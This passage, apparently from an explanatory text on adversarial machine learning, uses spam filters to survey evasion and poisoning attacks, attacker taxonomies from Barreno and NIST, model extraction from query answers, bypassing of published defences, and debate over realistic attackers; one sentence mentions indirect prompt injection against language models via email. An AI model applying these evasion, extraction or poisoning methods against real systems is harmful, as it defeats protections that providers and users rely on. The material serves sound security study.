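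Dalvi and colleagues listed similar contests outside email. Webmasters alter pages to raise their search rankings, fraudsters stop behaving in ways that have exposed them, and merchants redesign their sites to stop price-comparison programs from reading them.

### Accuracy on ordinary data does not measure resistance

Lowd and Meek's maxent filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but much easier to evade with queries. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack to show such differences. One filter might catch 99% of unaltered spam but only 60% after the spammer adds ten words, while another falls from 97% to 90%. A test on ordinary mail gives only the first point on each curve, where the spammer has added no words.

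Test data can also mislead without any attack. Barreno and colleagues cite a study by Mahoney and Chan, which found that a detector could tell intrusions from normal traffic in a standard dataset by accidental traces of how the data had been made. The phishing tests that took all their legitimate mail from Enron ran the same risk.

Designers can train for resistance, but they have to decide what kind of change to resist. Suppose an attacker changes the features of a linear filter by amounts δ₁ to δₙ. The score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and the largest possible drop depends on the attacker's limits:

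- If the changes may add up to at most B, ignoring signs, the largest drop is B × the largest weight.
- If each feature may change by at most B, the largest drop is B × the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs.

In the eight-word example filter, these come to 3.0 and 13.1 for B = 1. A spammer who adds a few words is closer to the first case, and someone who slightly alters every pixel of an image is in the second. Biggio and Roli describe a proof by Xu and colleagues that, for linear support vector machines, training against the worst change of a given kind is equivalent to ordinary training with a matching penalty on the weights. The designer penalises the largest weight to resist the spammer. This strengthens the case for even weights, although Zhang's experiment shows that evenness alone doesn't predict how many words a spammer needs.

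Making a filter more resistant to attack usually makes it less accurate. Barreno and colleagues expected this of defences in general, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an inherent trade-off between resistance and accuracy. The loss varies widely. Fleshman's filters lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy when their weights had to be non-negative, while Zhang's feature selection did not reduce accuracy significantly.

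### A claim of security needs a stated attacker

A filter that stops every spammer who adds words may still miss all those who replace them, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attackers along three axes in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and refined those axes in 2010.

The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit the errors of the finished classifier. Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning, and most exploratory attacks are evasion. The axis of security violation separates integrity attacks, which get harmful inputs accepted, from availability attacks, which stop the system from serving its users, usually by making it reject harmless inputs. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one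 particular input, to indiscriminate ones, which concern a broad class. The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations:

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: users lose legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, targeted | Lowd and Meek's search for the cheapest disguise of one message | Flooding one person's inbox with replies to spam |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Good-word lists that work on many different messages | Flooding many inboxes in an organisation |
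| Causative, targeted | Training the filter to accept one planned spam | The focused attack on SpamBayes |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Graham-Cumming's one-word messages, which weakened the bad words | The dictionary attack on SpamBayes |

In one of these attacks, the attacker floods an inbox by putting the victim's address in the "From" line of a large spam mailing, so that the victim receives the error messages, out-of-office replies and complaints. In another, the attacker prepares a filter for a planned spam by first sending innocent messages that contain the same words. Barreno and colleagues, for example, rearrange the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words can't distinguish the two, so training it on the second as legitimate mail makes it more likely to accept the first.

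Some attacks belong in more than one category. Barreno and colleagues classify good-word attacks as both targeted and indiscriminate, since a spammer can use the same words on one message or on thousands. The repeated-word attack on POPFile began as exploratory and became causative when the user corrected the filter.

The definitions also shifted between the two papers. In 2006, an availability attack was one that caused enough errors of either kind to make the system useless. In 2010, it was usually one that caused false positives. A flood of padded spam large enough to make people abandon their filter would be an availability attack under the earlier definition, but it fits better as an integrity attack under the later one.

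### What NIST's taxonomy adds and leaves out

The 2025 taxonomy covers much the same ground but divides it differently:

| Question | Barreno and colleagues (2010) | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attack happen? | It influences training, or exploits the finished classifier | During training or during deployment |
| What harm does it do? | Integrity or availability | Integrity, availability or privacy, plus misuse for generative systems |
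| How broad is it? | Targeted to indiscriminate | No separate dimension, but some attacks are named "targeted" |
| What can the attacker control? | Some of the training data, and the inputs sent later | Training data, labels, the model, its source code, test inputs, or queries |
| What does the attacker know? | The learning algorithm, and often something about the training data | Everything (white-box), part (grey-box), or little or nothing (black-box) |
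| What does the attack cost? | Costs for both sides, in the accompanying game | No separate dimension |

NIST's privacy category splits an attack that Barreno and colleagues treat as one. Lowd and Meek's attacker first measures a filter's weights, which NIST calls model extraction and counts as a privacy violation, and then uses them to send spam, which NIST calls evasion. NIST treats generative systems separately, and there the instructions that senders can hide in email to mislead a language model count as indirect prompt injection, which requires control of something the model reads.

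The term "black-box" can mislead, because every attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. They argue that even without exact knowledge of any of these, an attacker still knows what the system is for, and so has a rough idea of its data and features. For example, a spammer who has never seen a filter knows that it classifies email and that many people's legitimate mail contains "meeting".

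For spam, the most important factor that the distinction between white-box and black-box access omits is the cost of an attack. An attack such as Best-N can be worth its cost against a large shared filter but not against one that protects a single inbox. Cost also depends on the application, as do the physical limits on an attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, discusses these application-specific factors alongside its own taxonomy.

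A narrow but testable claim about Fleshman's filter would be that it stops an attacker who wants spam delivered, knows every weight, and can add any number of single words but can't remove or replace any.

### Answers to queries give a model away

Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that anyone with access to a publicly deployed intrusion detector could test attacks until one passed. Someone who knew the learning algorithm, they added, might learn a great deal from a few well-chosen tests. Lowd and Meek had already shown that an attacker could recover a linear filter's relative weights from its classifications.

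Researchers returned to the subject when companies began selling access to trained models over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first model-stealing attacks to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 extracted logistic regression models, decision trees and neural networks from several online services. That credit is fair for commercial services, but Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features had extracted linear classifiers eleven years earlier.

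A service that returns probabilities is easier to copy than one that returns only verdicts. For a logistic regression filter, the attacker can convert the probability of spam p back into the score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each answer then gives an equation whose unknowns are the constant and the weights. If the example filter reported probabilities, it would give an empty message a probability of 0.5, so the constant b is 0. It would give a message containing only "meeting" a probability of 1/21, or odds of 1/20, so the weight of "meeting" is −3.0. Seven more queries would reveal the other weights.

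Attackers can't recover larger models as completely. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible in general, because different models can give identical answers. This is true even of linear filters, since doubling all the weights and the threshold changes no verdict. The attacker can instead look for a model that behaves identically, but for neural networks finding one is NP-hard.

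An attacker rarely needs a perfect copy of the target model. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. Other attacks search for an evasion directly, without building a copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Lowd and Meek's algorithm used a median of 261,000 with a full dictionary. But many of the newer methods attack image classifiers, whose inputs can change by tiny amounts, and they may allow larger changes than a search for the smallest change that gets spam past a filter.

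So an attacker can learn enough from queries to attack a model, though not always enough to reconstruct it. Providers can limit queries, look for suspicious ones, or return less detailed results. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around the first two defenses. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one training example, doesn't help because it protects the training data, not the model.

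### A defence has to face attackers who adapt to it

In Barreno's game, the attacker's procedure can use the finished filter. In several spam tests, the defender moved last instead. Dalvi's spammer planned only against the old filter, and Kulal's program corrected misspellings that the attackers had chosen without knowing they would be corrected.

Šrndić and Laskov made the same mistake in 2013 with a detector for malicious PDF files. Their strongest attack got only 0.025% of the files past a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They suggested that the classifier's complicated transformation of the features protected it. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack would have suited a linear classifier but was too simple for this one.

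They and their colleagues had built an attack for curved boundaries that follows the gradient, a list of how fast the score changes with each feature. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same for every message, so an attacker who adds the strongest good words is already following it. With a curved boundary, the gradient varies from point to point, so the attacker computes it, changes the features slightly, and computes it again. Šrndić and Laskov later used this method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

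Defences for neural networks repeated the pattern on a larger scale. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Some of these defences had only hidden the gradient. If a classifier rounds its inputs before scoring them, for example, a tiny change has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and does not show the attacker how to change the input. The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

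The counts show that surviving a standard attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call for tests by attackers who know the defence and design their attack around it. The counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the researchers who ran the attacks chose which defences to target.

Surviving such a test doesn't prove a defense is secure, since somebody may find a better attack later. A few methods offer proofs, but only for a limited set of changes. Formal verification checks mathematically that no permitted change can alter a verdict, but it takes a lot of computation. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and can guarantee that the verdict will stay the same for any change within a certain distance, but it loses some accuracy.

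### Did the field begin with spam?

Biggio and Roli date the first seminal work in adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, soon followed by Lowd and Meek. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007, and poisoning attacks on several kinds of classifier had appeared by 2010. Many accounts start the field's history in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that almost invisible changes to a picture could fool a deep network. Biggio and Roli call that starting date the field's primary misconception.

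Biggio and Roli also argue that deep learning researchers rediscovered earlier ideas, such as training a substitute classifier and testing attacks on it. They have a stake in this claim, since their 2013 paper is one of the works they say others overlooked. But the dates support their claim about evasion attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues date the spam work to the same year as they do.

NIST's history also lists a still earlier evasion attack, by Kearns and Li in 1988. This seems to be a misclassification. Barreno and colleagues describe Kearns and Li's work, in its 1993 version, as a theory of corrupted training data, which makes it poisoning. It proves that an attacker can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε by controlling a share β of the training examples, if

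β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 1%, this is about 0.99% of the examples. The theorem also lets the attacker control the labels, so it doesn't apply directly to spammers whose messages are correctly labelled. But the theory of learning from malicious data is older than the spam papers, so spam is a better starting point for the study of evasion than for adversarial learning as a whole.

One important new finding in 2014 was that changes too small for people to see could make a network misclassify a picture. In padded spam, anyone who opens the message can see the padding unless the sender hides it. Szegedy and colleagues had set out to study what a network had learned, not how to attack it, and they expected that changing its answer would take visible changes to the objects in a picture.

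### The argument about realistic attackers

After 2014, much of the research looked for the smallest change that would fool an image classifier. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that few of these papers described a situation in which a real attacker would be limited to such small changes. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

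Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, also thought that image recognition had few real adversaries and computer security had many. They thought researchers focused on images partly because images were convenient to work with. Any change to a pixel gives a valid picture, but changing one byte of a malicious program may stop it from running. It may not even make sense to call a change to a program small. For example, an instruction to write to a file could be replaced with one to read from a file or one to write to the system settings, and neither is obviously the smaller change.

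In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial system that checks web pages for phishing and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Among about 4,600 such cases, they identified 100 in which somebody had altered the page to fool the classifier. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

That sample can't show how all attackers behave, because it contains only pages that the system classified with low confidence. An attack that made the system confident in a wrong answer would not appear in it. But other cases fit the same pattern. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures. According to US prosecutors, one man got past it with wigs as part of a $2.5 million unemployment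 fraud.

Researchers have defended the stronger attacks as tests. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to test a system and its defences in the worst case. A simple attack also shows only what was enough to beat the current defence, and attackers may do more when they have to. Biggio and Roli accept tiny changes as a measure of a model's sensitivity, but not as a test of its security. To test security, they would let the attacker use all the permitted change to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible.

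The spam record mostly supports the critics' view of how attackers behave. Cutwail's customers revised messages until a copy of SpamAssassin passed them, and there is no published evidence that spammers ever ran Best-N. But spam research had the same problem, because Lowd and Meek also looked for the smallest change, which a spammer who hides the added words doesn't need.

### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

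A spam filter can make some mistakes without doing much harm. A missed spam wastes a few seconds, and a user can often find a blocked message in the spam folder. Spammers also have to send many messages to make money, so the provider soon has thousands of examples of a successful trick to use for retraining. Biggio and Roli think reacting to attacks this way can sometimes be more convenient and effective than trying to anticipate them all.

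One defence that Barreno and colleagues reviewed in 2010, taken from existing work on online prediction, shows how much depends on volume. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and gives more weight to those that have made the fewest mistakes. Even if the attacker controls the data, the average loss approaches that of the best expert. With M experts and losses between 0 and 1, a standard limit on the average extra loss after K rounds is

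√( ln M / 2K )

With ten experts, this is about 0.001 per message over a million messages, but 0.34 per round over ten rounds, which is nearly useless. If each round could end in a disaster, even a low average would help little, and the best expert might be among those that failed.

Testing is also difficult when attacks are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A mail provider can collect that many in moments. If a system faces only one serious attack in several years, its evaluators have to make up trials in advance, and these may not resemble what a determined attacker eventually tries.

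Frequent retraining is also more dangerous when learning the wrong thing would be harmful. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack on Autograph, a program that learned to recognise computer worms from the traffic of infected machines. The attacker made one machine appear infected and then sent traffic from it that resembled legitimate requests, so Autograph learned to block the legitimate requests. In another case, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had learned racist and offensive comments from people who talked to it.

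In some respects, spam makes defending a classifier look harder than it is elsewhere. A spammer can add almost any words to a message without spoiling the pitch, whereas a malware author has to keep the program working. Spammers can also test a filter by opening an email account, while attackers in other fields may have no easy way to test a system they can't access.

This difference also exists within email. A phishing message written for one employee in a company's accounts department has the same format as bulk spam, but the attacker may need only one success. The filter may never receive a second copy to learn from, and if the employee pays, blocking any number of advertisements doesn't make up for the lost money.
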